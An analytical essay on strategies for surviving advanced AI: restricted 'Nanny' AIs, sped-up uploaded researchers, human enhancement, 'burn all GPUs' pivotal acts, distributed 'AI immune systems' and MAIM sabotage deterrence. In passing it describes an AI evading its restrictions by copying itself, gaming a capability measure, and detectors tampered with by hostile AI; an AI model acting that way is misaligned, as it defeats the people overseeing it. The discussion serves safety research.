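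But his argument is stronger against some of the Nanny's inhibitions than others. The ban on changing goals should be fairly stable, since Muehlhauser himself expects advanced AIs to preserve their final goals. The ban on rapidly becoming more intelligent is less secure, since greater intelligence would help the Nanny cure diseases and catch rogue developers. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that even an AI that wanted to keep such a restriction might get round it by making a copy of itself without one.

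The word "rapidly" also leaves room for slow growth. If some measure of the Nanny's ability rose by only 2% a year, it would be about 52 times as high after 200 years. Its designers would then face a slow version of the goal-stability problem they had built a limited AI to avoid. They could prevent this by fixing an upper limit on its ability, but they would first need a measure of ability that the Nanny couldn't game.

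Goertzel's confidence also came from the kind of AI he expected. He thought designers could fairly easily turn an AI into a Nanny if it had explicitly written goals, as in his own OpenCog project, but that this might be harder with a close copy of the human brain whose workings they barely understood. The leading AI systems of 2026 are closer to the second case, because they are large neural networks whose behaviour comes mostly from training, and their developers can't simply add a 200-year term to a list of goals. This weakens the fourth premise, although it also makes a fully aligned superintelligence harder to build.

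How much the objection matters depends on timing. Suppose that a reckless developer will build superintelligence in 20 years, that a safe Nanny would take 18 years and that a full solution would take 25. The Nanny takes most of the work of a full solution, as Muehlhauser and Salamon say, but it is still worth building because it arrives two years before the disaster. If it took 22 years, it would come too late to help. Goertzel and a co-author took the possibility of a late Nanny seriously. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, they acknowledged that a dramatically self-improving AI might be easier to create than a constrained Nanny.

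If building a safe Nanny requires everything that a full solution requires, whoever could build one could build a safe superintelligence instead, and would have no alignment research left to do during the 200 years. They might still want the time to decide what goal a superintelligence should have.

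## Making the researchers faster or smarter

Goertzel's guardian would hold back the rest of the world for 200 years while researchers worked at an ordinary pace. Researchers who thought 10,000 times faster would do 200 years of thinking in about a week, so they might not need anyone to hold back the world. Arbital illustrates pivotal acts with a case like this.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

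The developers in the example have a limited AI that can build molecular-scale machines. They have restricted it from modelling human minds in great detail, which should make it harder for the AI to manipulate them. They ask it for a device that will scan human brains and run them at high speed with as little error as possible, and they use it to upload fifty researchers. An upload is a copy of a person's mind that runs on a computer, and each one here runs 10,000 times faster than the original.

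In one calendar year, each researcher would live through 10,000 subjective years, so the team could finish a decade-long project in under nine hours. Hiring 500,000 ordinary researchers for a year would provide the same total amount of labour, but it would help much less because a lot of research is serial. For example, someone has to write a proof before anyone else can check it for mistakes. According to Arbital, the uploads would do "decades or centuries of unrushed serial research", and three centuries would take them about eleven days.

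Rival projects would still reach superintelligence on the same date, but the uploads could do far more alignment research before then. A six-month lead would give the uploads time for 5,000 years of research. But that lead would also have to cover everything that happens outside the computer. Once the uploads had a solution, someone would have to build the aligned superintelligence and use it before a rival finished. The advantage would disappear if a rival got the same device.

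Arbital counts the upload as pivotal even though the researchers "might not succeed" in solving alignment. Before the upload, fifty people are racing the rest of the world at equal speed. Afterwards, they have practically unlimited time to check their work, which completely changes their best strategy. According to Arbital, this could by itself make the difference between an AI that achieves almost none of the possible value and one that achieves almost all of it. But extra speed only helps if these researchers can solve the problem at all. If there is a 40% chance that people of their ability could ever do it, extra speed can't raise the odds above 40%.

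### Work that speed doesn't help

Uploading researchers wouldn't make computer tests run faster or cells grow faster. To an upload, an hour-long computer test would seem to last fourteen months, and a three-month training run for a large AI would seem to last 2,500 years. Suppose a project would take ordinary researchers fifty years, with 10% of that time spent waiting for experiments. Uploads could do the 45 years of thinking in less than two days, but the experiments would still take five years, so the whole project would go only ten times faster. That is too slow if a rival is a year away. If the experiments took up 1% of the time instead, the uploads would finish in about six months.

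So the value of uploading depends on how much of alignment research is thinking. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the enhancement advocate Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) describes AGI as a one-shot problem, in which the first failure kills everyone, so researchers can't learn by trying everything and must rely on theory and foresight. If he is right, alignment suits uploads well. But researchers who study neural networks learn a great deal by training and testing them, and sped-up copies of those researchers would spend most of their subjective time waiting for results. A limited AI that could build faster computers for them would shorten the wait, though not for experiments in the physical world.

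The research needed for the first upload could also be dangerous. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) says that scientists have some understanding of what happens in a neuron within a second, but know little about the slower processes that thinking also needs. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems would be quite bad, because partial knowledge of the brain would help people build AI before anyone could emulate a whole person. Arbital's list of existential catastrophes also includes a brain scan so detailed that someone works out the brain's algorithms and builds a hostile AI from them.

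The limited AI in the example would skip this stage by delivering a finished device, provided that nobody leaked the scans. But it has to design the device without simulating whole brains as test cases, so the first people uploaded would be the test subjects. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation carries a much higher risk than other ways of enhancing people of value drift, a change in what someone cares about. The brain structures most involved in values are less uniform than the cortex, so they are harder to model accurately. A team of uploads might reason brilliantly but want something slightly different from what the original researchers wanted.

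### Raising smarter people first

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, describe a different obstacle in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable in principle, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that merely looks convincing. Speeding up those researchers might not help, just as alchemists running at 10,000 times normal speed might only have produced more alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust plans to have AIs do the research for the same reason. They would prefer people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, because such people might notice when they were fooling themselves. A problem that allows only one attempt demands the kind of ability Einstein showed when he worked out general relativity from limited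 evidence, long before satellites showed its effect on clocks.

Benson-Tilsen wants many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. His preferred method is germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell that carries many genetic variants associated with high intelligence. Existing genetic scores explain at least 12% of the variation in IQ, and he calculates that very strong selection on such a score could add 50 points, or a little over three standard deviations. If the spread around the new average stayed the same, roughly one such child in 9,000 would reach his target, so a team of fifty would require about 450,000 births.

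This estimate extrapolates a long way, since nobody has tested whether the effects of so many variants keep adding up. Scientists also don't fully know how to give an engineered cell the chemical settings that a healthy embryo needs. Egg and sperm cells carry these settings, which control which genes are active. Benson-Tilsen (2026), in *SFF's HSEE grant round*, was still looking for researchers to work on this problem.

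Even if the technology were ready, the children would have to grow up. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), a defence of germline engineering, puts this delay at at least 15 to 20 years and concedes that the method is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years. A critic commenting on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) thinks a child born today would take 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher.

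Enhancing adults is probably no quicker than reprogenetics. Geneticists can learn from the billions of people already alive, but nobody has comparable data on treatments that make adults smarter. Researchers would have to run many experiments one after another, each of which could take months or years, so *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* estimates that adult methods will take decades without a huge investment. For the most direct method, editing the genes in an adult's brain cells, Benson-Tilsen optimistically puts the maximum gain at two or three standard deviations.

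### Why enhancement needs a long halt

The plan would take 45 years if the technology took another ten, the children took twenty to grow up, and their research took fifteen. Defenders of germline engineering use similar figures. In one of their examples, AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and finding a solution in year 40 instead of year 50 reduces existential risk by about five percentage points.

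That is a good reason to speed up the work, but the same assumption gives only a 13% chance of reaching year 40 without AGI. If the annual chance of AGI being built were 10%, that figure would be 1.5%. To give an 80% chance of reaching year 40 without AGI, a halt would have to keep the annual chance to about 0.6%.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They say that enhancement is not a plan for surviving a breakthrough in 2028 or 2032 and can't run alongside AI development, because even enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment. The companies building frontier AI would have to shut down first. Yudkowsky and Soares consider enhancement the most promising use of the time that they know of, but not the only one. The defenders of germline engineering ask "what is a pause for?", since a halt would be wasted without work towards a lasting solution. If enhancement is the only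 way out, finishing it a year sooner is worth as much as making the halt last a year longer.

Smarter people could also make the halt harder to enforce, because some of them might want to build AGI. Benson-Tilsen replies that extra intelligence helps the careful side more. Someone who just wants to build a powerful AI can learn from repeated failures, while someone who wants a safe one has to get it right the first time and therefore needs more insight. This is plausible, but the advantage doesn't help if one talented group evades the ban before the careful side finishes. Inspectors would have to become more capable as the first enhanced generation grew up.

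It is also unclear who should have access to enhancement. Benson-Tilsen wants it to be widely available, because a small group that had it to itself might escape society's control. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest enhancing a "crack team" and grant that people could reasonably fear a power grab. They expect the problem to be manageable if the team members start out visibly altruistic, become smarter only slowly and work in a well-designed institution. They also say humans come "pre-aligned", because enhanced people would still have ordinary human brains and emotions. Cederborg objects that a small change in values may be enough to make such a team hurry.

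### How a team with unlimited time could run out of it

In *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, Cederborg makes the conditions as favourable as he can. A group of enhanced people keeps improving its enhancement method, but gives each new version to only a quarter of its members in case of side effects. The group then builds a limited AI that uploads everyone, permanently removes the threat from rivals, keeps the members calm and sane, and guarantees that any AI they launch will pursue exactly the goal they choose. With no external time pressure left, the members plan to spend a very long time studying the leading proposal for a sovereign AI, in which nobody has found a serious flaw.

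The newest generation realises that the latest enhancement has changed its values. The others could discover this at any moment, and a majority can take away a member's vote. Even if nobody finds out, the next generation will probably have different values again. The newest members will lose their say over the details of the sovereign, such as how it settles disagreements and who can veto its launch, unless they push for a launch now and risk a flaw that nobody has found. Cederborg compares them to a person on a project to build an AI that will do whatever billions of chimpanzees want. People in that position might well take a calculated risk.

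They might also get their way. A launch needs a simple majority, so a quarter of the group has to win over just over a third of the rest. The newest members are probably the most persuasive, since selecting for good new ideas also tends to select for the ability to convince others of them. They can also argue honestly, because the next generation might indeed have alien values and hide them. If they succeed, the sovereign launches without proper study, even though no rival threatens the group. Cederborg calls this internal time pressure.

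He admits that every extra detail makes the scenario less likely, and that the newest generation might simply confess. But he aims to show that removing all rivals doesn't guarantee time to examine a goal, and one coherent scenario is enough for that. It doesn't show how often this would happen. Running the group at high speed would make matters worse, because its politics would speed up along with its research. At 10,000 times normal speed, a ten-year power struggle could begin and end while the outside supervisors slept.

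In Cederborg's second example, ordinary people control the limited AI, and it will permit a sovereign only if two thirds of them vote for one. One faction has enough support today, but a minority with different values grows every year. If the faction had 70% support and lost half a percentage point a year, it would have less than seven years to launch its preferred AI, even though the limited AI could protect everyone indefinitely. This example is more worrying because it needs neither enhancement nor secrets. Electorates change all the time, and politicians often hurry to pass laws before they lose a majority.

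### Does such an act still count as pivotal?

Cederborg originally claimed in the title of his post that a "Pivotal Act AI" might not buy a lot of time. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that "something which does not buy ample time is not a pivotal act". Another commenter, Martin Randall, cited Arbital's upload example and replied that an act also qualifies if it drastically raises the probability of a win. Wentworth marked his agreement. Randall was right about the definition, but Wentworth's objection shows how easily people assume that stopping every rival also buys plenty of time.

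Cederborg changed the title anyway, for a different reason. A pivotal act has to be positive, and launching his limited AI might be a mistake overall, because making it possible to hit any chosen target also makes it easier for someone to give a sovereign a terrible goal. Another commenter added that people may not be able to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal.

Cederborg then offered a clearer case, in which the UN Security Council authorises an AI that shuts down every unauthorised project just before one of them would almost certainly have killed everyone. A global electorate must quickly choose a goal for the sovereign, and all but one of the proposals are good. Under the bad one, people would live happily for centuries but gradually lose interest in living longer, until humanity died out after a few dozen generations. Launching the first AI clearly improves humanity's chances,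 but voters have very little time to find the bad proposal.

### Voting rules that would ease the pressure

A higher threshold is the simplest change. If a launch needed two thirds of the enhanced group, the newest quarter would have to persuade 56% of the others instead of a third. This makes a rushed launch harder, but the newest members would still want one. In the referendum example, the two-thirds rule creates the deadline, but the faction that falls below two thirds doesn't immediately lose to its opponents. At half a point a year, the opponents would need about 67 years to grow from one third to two thirds, and neither side could launch anything until then.

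Requiring two votes, years apart, would do more. A faction that expected to lose the second vote would gain nothing by rushing the first, as long as it couldn't use the first to change the rules. Uploads could live through a ten-year cooling-off period in nine hours of outside time, so the interval would have to follow the outside calendar, or the limited AI would have to slow them to normal speed while other people checked the proposal.

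The group could also give each generation a permanent veto over any launch. Since nobody could launch a sovereign without the newest members, they would have much less to fear from waiting and would be freer to admit that their values had changed. The drawback is that any generation could block a launch forever, turning a delay meant for research into a permanent ban. A narrower guarantee, protecting the things that only a minority cares about, would reduce the stakes without giving that minority control over everything else. But someone would have to write the guarantee without knowing what future generations will care about.

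None of these rules would help if the newest members sincerely convinced everyone else that waiting was too dangerous, because they would then win both votes and face no veto. Cederborg's answer is to look for flaws in proposed goals now. Finding a flaw makes a bad launch less likely even if nobody has a good replacement goal, and people who do this work today would not lose a vote by taking their time.

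## Destroying the world's AI chips

The best-known example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips developers use to train and run most large AI systems. Yudkowsky used the example in online discussions in 2021 and again in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone.

He doesn't recommend it. He thinks every act drastic enough to work lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies people consider acceptable to discuss, so he picked one he could honestly disown as his example. He calls destroying the chips a "mild overestimate" of the power an AI would need to stop anyone else from destroying the world. An AI that had to find every GPU on Earth without hurting anybody would be needlessly hard to align. In 2021 he had an easier act in mind, but he didn't name it.

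He also uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking how each would help align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. Many proposals fail this test because they apply only to systems too weak for the job or wouldn't make a strong enough system safe. He would consider an AI safe enough if it carried out such a task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

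### Why a weak act wouldn't be enough

Yudkowsky expects that within two years of the first actor becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If all the leading companies held back, weaker ones would still gain that ability later. He thinks only a complete, worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove this time limit.

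A cautious developer could build an AI too weak to be dangerous, but that wouldn't stop a careless rival from building a dangerous one six months later. A "pivotal weak act" would have to stop every other project, use an AI too weak to do serious harm, and be something people can't already do without AI. Yudkowsky says no such act exists, because he thinks these requirements conflict. Developers can't stop rival projects today because their rivals are about as capable as they are and don't want to stop. An AI that could overcome this resistance would have to find strategies its makers couldn't find, and that ability would make it dangerous. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its safety features keep working. The AI's makers also couldn't practise the whole task, since other people would notice a failed attempt to burn all GPUs.

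This is a strong argument against any plan in which one laboratory overpowers unwilling rivals, but a weaker one against plans that change what the rivals want. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch's first post on the subject, describes a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone with unlimited technical ability would need no allies, and someone with unlimited political power would need no advanced AI. The major governments could close the large data centres in their own countries with their existing police if they wanted to.

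That wouldn't refute Yudkowsky, because an act people can carry out now doesn't have to wait for AI. But it shows how much his conclusion depends on a political judgement. He considers having a language model spread scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, and thinks it would be "cool" but wouldn't stop anyone. He is probably right about Twitter, but the argument about weak AIs doesn't settle whether anything else could persuade governments.

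### How long the delay would last

Destroying the chips once would buy little time if the factories survived. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of installed chips from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was doubling about every ten months. If the industry's output kept growing as before, it would replace all the lost computing power in about the same time.

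The delay to a future project could be shorter still, because most of the chips it would use don't exist yet. Suppose AGI becomes possible once the world has four times today's computing power. At the same growth rate, reaching that level would normally take 20 months. If every existing chip disappeared today, it would take about 23 months, a delay of about three months.

Destroying the factories as well would buy more time. In *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. American factories built in the 2010s took about 918 days. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached high-volume production there in late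 2024.

Rebuilding the whole industry would take longer than rebuilding one factory, because everyone would need the same equipment at once. The Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, sold 44 of them in 2024. At that rate, supplying 200 would take about four and a half years. Governments could speed this up by spending more and giving AI chips priority, but the damage could also slow it down by disrupting ASML's suppliers. Rebuilding might plausibly take three to ten years, but nobody has ever had to rebuild the industry from nothing.

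Participants in the 2021 discussion disagreed about whether a delay of this size would matter. One thought that destroying every chip factory wouldn't be pivotal, because people would rebuild them within a generation and be "in the same position". Another replied that if AI were going to kill everyone in six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. Those proportions are right, but researchers would also lose the chips they use for experiments. Work that is mainly theoretical could continue, but researchers who study large neural networks would have little to study until the chips were replaced, when the delay would be nearly over.

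Meanwhile, other people could keep improving AI algorithms on paper. This would create an overhang, a stock of ideas that speeds up progress once chips are available again. If the computing power needed for AGI halved every two years, developers would need only an eighth as much after six years. They could therefore build AGI well before the industry had replaced everything it lost.

### Keeping the chips from coming back

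Defenders of pivotal acts accept that one round of destruction isn't enough. In the comments on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, one says that melting the GPUs wouldn't be pivotal unless something also prevented people from making new ones. A participant in the 2021 discussion had said, more specifically, that the act would count as pivotal if it also stopped anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU. This would suspend AGI development indefinitely "pending an unlock".

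The single act would then become a permanent job. Someone, or some AI, would have to decide what counts as a GPU and keep enforcing that decision against people with strong reasons to evade it. Commenters in 2021 pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and that chip designers would work out how to build AI chips that fell outside the enforcer's definition. The enforcer could ban more kinds of computer, but supply chains and hospitals run on ordinary computers, so each extension of the ban would do more economic damage. The enforcer would also have to stop people from linking many small, permitted machines into a large one.

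One critic in the comments on Critch's post expects every government to treat the team that destroyed the chips as an enemy. The team would need an AI that could defeat those governments' armed forces, and would then have to replace the governments or win them over. An AI that could do all this safely doesn't seem much easier to build than a fully aligned one. A defender answered that a pivotal act needn't anger governments, but didn't offer a realistic example. The critic replied that if the plan is workable, at least one version of it should look feasible.

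Yudkowsky had conceded part of this in 2021. When a commenter asked what would stop the nearest government from arresting the team and seizing its AI, he agreed he couldn't see how anyone would realistically get into this position. The least implausible route he could think of was for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to make an emergency pact with Singapore. The commenter doubted this would help, because a larger country would be tempted to take the AI from a small one. Yudkowsky also said that the difficulty of a pivotal act includes the difficulty of keeping things from "falling over immediately afterwards".

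In the comments on Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Bensinger prefers a less destructive act. An AGI would build fast emulations of the best human thinkers, and thousands of copies would monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before any became dangerous. This would spare nearly all the world's computers and wouldn't require a definition of a GPU, since the copies could judge each project individually. But they would have to keep watching for as long as anyone could build AGI, and, like any team of uploads, their values might drift or they might develop internal politics. Like the chip ban, the plan has no exit condition until somebody specifies who may stop the enforcement and what they would need to know first.

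### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch argues that merely planning such an act makes the world more dangerous. He is responding to people who want the first laboratory with a safe AGI to shut down all its competitors by force. He had met at least a dozen who meant this seriously, and others who joked about it so ambiguously that outsiders could easily have believed them.

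The plan would first affect the laboratory itself, which would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch expects such people to be bad at working with outsiders and suspicious of colleagues who disagree. After years of preparing for one decisive moment, they would also feel pressure to use their AI as soon as it seemed ready. Staff who left would tell other companies about the plan, and those companies would have good reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety. They would then take more risks to reach AGI first.

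A laboratory's plan to destroy the world's AI chips could frighten rivals into building AGI faster, which would use up time the act was supposed to buy. If destroying the chips would delay AGI by five years, but fear of the plan led rivals to finish two years sooner, the net gain would be three years. The two lost years would come before anyone had a safe AGI, when alignment researchers most needed them. If the laboratory never carried out the act, the plan would only have made AGI arrive two years sooner.

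The forum post *Claim* describes one way this could happen, using a simple game in which two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. A catastrophe is worth −1 to both, the status quo is worth 0, and a safe AI is worth more to whoever builds it than to the other developer. Suppose that each attempt has a 30% chance of causing catastrophe, and that a safe AI is worth 1 to the developer who builds it and 0.5 to the other.

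If one developer is already racing, staying out is worth 0.05 to the other (0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3). If neither can stop the other after winning and the second developer joins, both eventually build an AI, and the world has to survive two 30% risks. Joining is then worth about −0.14 (0.49 × 0.75 − 0.51), so the second developer stays out. If the winner can immediately shut down the loser, there is only one risk, and joining is worth about 0.23 (0.7 × 0.75 − 0.3). The ability to perform a pivotal act therefore makes the race worth joining. The numbers are invented, and the post's author didn't check the results carefully, so the calculation shows only that the effect Critch fears is possible, even between developers who aren't afraid of each other.

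One commenter on Critch's post doubts that the intention makes much difference, since companies already have more than enough reason to race. This is plausible for companies but less so for governments, which might ignore a company that only sought profit but respond to one that planned to destroy their computers. Another commenter argues that a lab's initial attitude is irrelevant, because an aligned AGI would talk its makers out of a bad pivotal act and into a good one. That would reassure rivals only if they trusted the AGI to be aligned, and they fear it won't be.

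A more moderate position is that nobody should found a company to perform a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning team that finds itself able to perform one should do so. The commenter who suggests this wants to spread it as a norm, and thinks well-meaning teams wouldn't race each other, since each would be happy for another to succeed. But rivals would also hear of the norm, and if they doubted that a team was well-meaning or that its AI was safe, the norm would frighten them much as an explicit plan would.

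### Can outsiders be persuaded instead?

Critch agrees that the world can't allow other AGI projects to continue indefinitely after the first succeeds, but he denies that the first laboratory has to stop them itself. He argues that before the laboratory reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who hadn't taken the danger seriously, and those outsiders could then help to regulate the technology. He thinks humanity should be able to shut down AI hardware in an emergency, but that AGI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to build that ability.

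Wentworth replied that governments hadn't banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more infectious or deadly, although they had seen alarming demonstrations and had plenty of ideas for regulating it. That should have been the easier case, since everybody knows what a plague is and no giant industry backs the research. Yudkowsky told Critch to get it banned first, and then they could talk about the much harder thing. Another commenter thought AI might differ in a helpful way, because dangerous pathogens mostly threaten individuals, whereas an AI that could overthrow a government would threaten the people who make the laws.

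About a year later, Wentworth wrote that he should lose some credit for his prediction, though perhaps not much. Governments still hadn't banned research on more capable AI and he didn't expect them to, but they had moved slightly closer to stopping it. This is weak evidence for Critch, because taking an interest in a danger falls far short of jointly stopping a profitable technology.

Wentworth also complains that Critch lists the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. He thinks that aiming to act alone makes success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others would react. He gives no calculation for this, and it is hard to see where such a large advantage would come from, given how badly the plan to burn all GPUs fares once governments respond. But he is right that the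 comparison matters, because a plan with many side effects could still be better than an alternative with almost no chance of success.

### A pivotal outcome without a single actor

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch describes an alternative called a pivotal process, in which the separate actions of many states and companies lead to a pivotal outcome, a state of the world that puts humanity on a safer path. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a distributed network of devices physically shuts down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices and various states installed them in their own territory. Critch thinks the process would be safer because the world would change piece by piece and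 nobody would have reason to fear a sudden attack.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

He is right about the end state. An immune system that leaves out one large country protects nobody from an AI built there, and including that country against its will takes as much force as a pivotal act. Critch's process differs in how most of the world reaches that state. A government that installs the devices under its own laws answers to courts and voters, and gives its neighbours less reason to hurry. This leaves fewer countries to coerce, perhaps only a few, but those could include the most powerful.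 A treaty would have to settle whether they limit their own chips.

The immune system would also have to detect rogue AI, and a commenter on the same post points out that nobody knows how to do this reliably. A detector that reacted too readily would shut down harmless computers, perhaps in another country, while a cautious one would miss some rogue AIs. Even an accurate detector would need regular updates as AI changed, and each update would give a hostile AI a new chance to tamper with it. Another commenter, who works on secure hardware and software, describes safeguards that would make tampering much harder, such as isolating the central computer and having people review each alert. But they add that a detector can fail without being hacked if it doesn't recognise a rogue AI.

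Bensinger makes a different objection to calling a distributed process "safer". An action can be less likely to cause a disaster itself but leave the world more likely to suffer one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked tests that might have been faulty, and the lack of testing did much more harm than those tests would have done. Similarly, a committee of states might avoid doing anything reckless but act too slowly to stop a project that kills everyone. This objection assumes that such a project is only a few years away when the process begins, so Critch's approach looks better the earlier it starts.

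### Does the danger have to end in a single event?

The critic who compared AI safety with the safety of a nuclear power plant, apparently the researcher Jan Kulveit, goes further than Critch in doubting that safety has to come from any major event. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, he challenges readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. He thinks the gradual pressures he favours could move the world towards safety without anyone recognising a decisive step at the time. Bensinger considers AGI an exception to such patterns and answers that humanity will die unless it uses some new technology to stop AGI from spreading.

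The case for many layers of safeguards depends on whether they would fail independently. If five independent safeguards each missed one dangerous project in five, only about one project in 3,000 would get past them all. But a superintelligence that could defeat one safeguard might be able to defeat the rest. If 1% of dangerous projects could beat every safeguard, adding more wouldn't help. With ten dangerous projects a year, the chance of stopping them all for a decade would be only 37%. Layers would still be valuable if they reduced the number of dangerous projects that people started.

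This is why Raemon's requirement that humanity somehow leave the acute risk period still holds despite Kulveit's criticism. The risk could fall year after year until it was negligible, without the period ending on a particular day. But safeguards would have to keep improving faster than the means of destroying the world became easier to obtain, and a collection of modest improvements wouldn't guarantee this.

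In a similar exchange under Critch's second post, a critic gives planned pivotal acts a 2–5% chance of being the solution, and Bensinger gives pivotal processes the same chance. The critic thinks they disagree partly because they differ on how likely catastrophe is by default, since someone who expects to die anyway has less to lose from a drastic gamble. Bensinger replies that he doesn't see a pivotal act as a desperate gamble. He thinks only a very specific approach will lead to a good outcome, and that some pivotal act may be that approach. He suggests that both sides discuss both options in public, so that humanity is better prepared for whichever turns out to be necessary.

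Another commenter thinks the argument can't get much further without a concrete process to examine. A world in which nobody has the hardware for AGI would clearly be safe from it while that lasted. But Critch offered the immune system only as a placeholder, and said it would need many more details before it was adequate.

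## Sabotaging rival projects, and the record of strikes on nuclear programmes

A government can try to stop a rival AI project by threatening to disable it, which is much less drastic than destroying every AI chip on Earth. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set out this strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches its nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, the United States and China would each hold back from building superintelligence because each expected the other to sabotage the attempt.

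### How the stalemate would work

A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that could defeat every rival, even nuclear-armed ones. If it lost control of the superintelligence, everyone else would be in danger too. Other powerful states therefore have a strong reason to interfere before the project succeeds, and the three authors expect them to do so whether or not anyone recommends it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that states already have the means to interfere. Large data centres are hard to put underground, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

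They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs take over all the research needed to build better AIs. This could quickly turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. A government that saw a rival preparing a recursion would respond mildly at first and more harshly if the rival carried on, giving the rival several chances to back down before anyone used serious force.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't say exactly how long this could last, but they hope to hold off destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to a more stable arrangement that they can verify. In the meantime, governments would discuss their red lines, the thresholds that would provoke sabotage, and develop ways to inspect data centres and check where AI chips are. They would also avoid fortifying their own AI projects too heavily, since rivals can't deter a project they can't disable.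 *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that governments keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands and make more chips at home. Its most hopeful outcome is an internationally supervised project that moves slowly towards superintelligence, takes few risks and shares the benefits.

MAIM therefore buys time and includes the outline of a second plan. But inspections and chip tracking would only make the stalemate more stable, and governments would still have to agree on what alignment research must show before the supervised project could begin.

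### Would the threat stop anyone?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) accepts that states would act to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but doubts that threats of sabotage would deter the rival. Deterrence can work by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, or by punishment, which makes the rival worse off even if the project succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial, and MIRI thinks sabotage would probably only delay a project. Developers who noticed sabotage in a training run could go back to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have affected.

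MIRI also draws on tabletop exercises in which people play the American and Chinese governments. In these games, the two sides have often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both have continued more slowly. MIRI admits the sample is small, but the pattern is plausible. If sabotage halved the speed of both sides, a project that needed two years would take four, and the race would be as close as before.

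The threat of delay is a weak deterrent to a government that thinks it could win permanent security. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values winning at 100, a failed attempt at -5 and staying out at 0. It would go ahead unless it thought sabotage had more than a 95% chance of success. If failure also brought a wider conflict, lowering its value to -55, a 65% chance of sabotage would deter it. This is why MIRI expects MAIM to shift towards punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would be much more likely to get out of control.

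Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a government loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well keep going and hope to avoid sabotage. That would be right if halting brought nothing in return. But a government that halts as part of a mutual arrangement also gets its rival to halt, whereas the victim of sabotage may fall behind.

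Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if a rival races anyway. The rival would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow it down, and it might switch to less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it fortified everything and refused to negotiate, other governments would at least know what it intended. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, though that would achieve less than a stalemate.

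The two sides also disagree about red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these needn't be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test where the threshold lies. However, a cyberattack that shut down the power grid would be obvious, whereas a laboratory can hand its research over to AIs a little at a time. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this the "salami slicing problem", because no single step seems to justify an attack.

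MIRI also points out a circularity, since governments would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat but are supposed to use the threat to obtain the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect ordinary spying to get the process started. They also think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is more doubtful that rivals can reliably observe each other's progress. If a recursion took only weeks, as MIRI fears it might, even good spies could report it too late.

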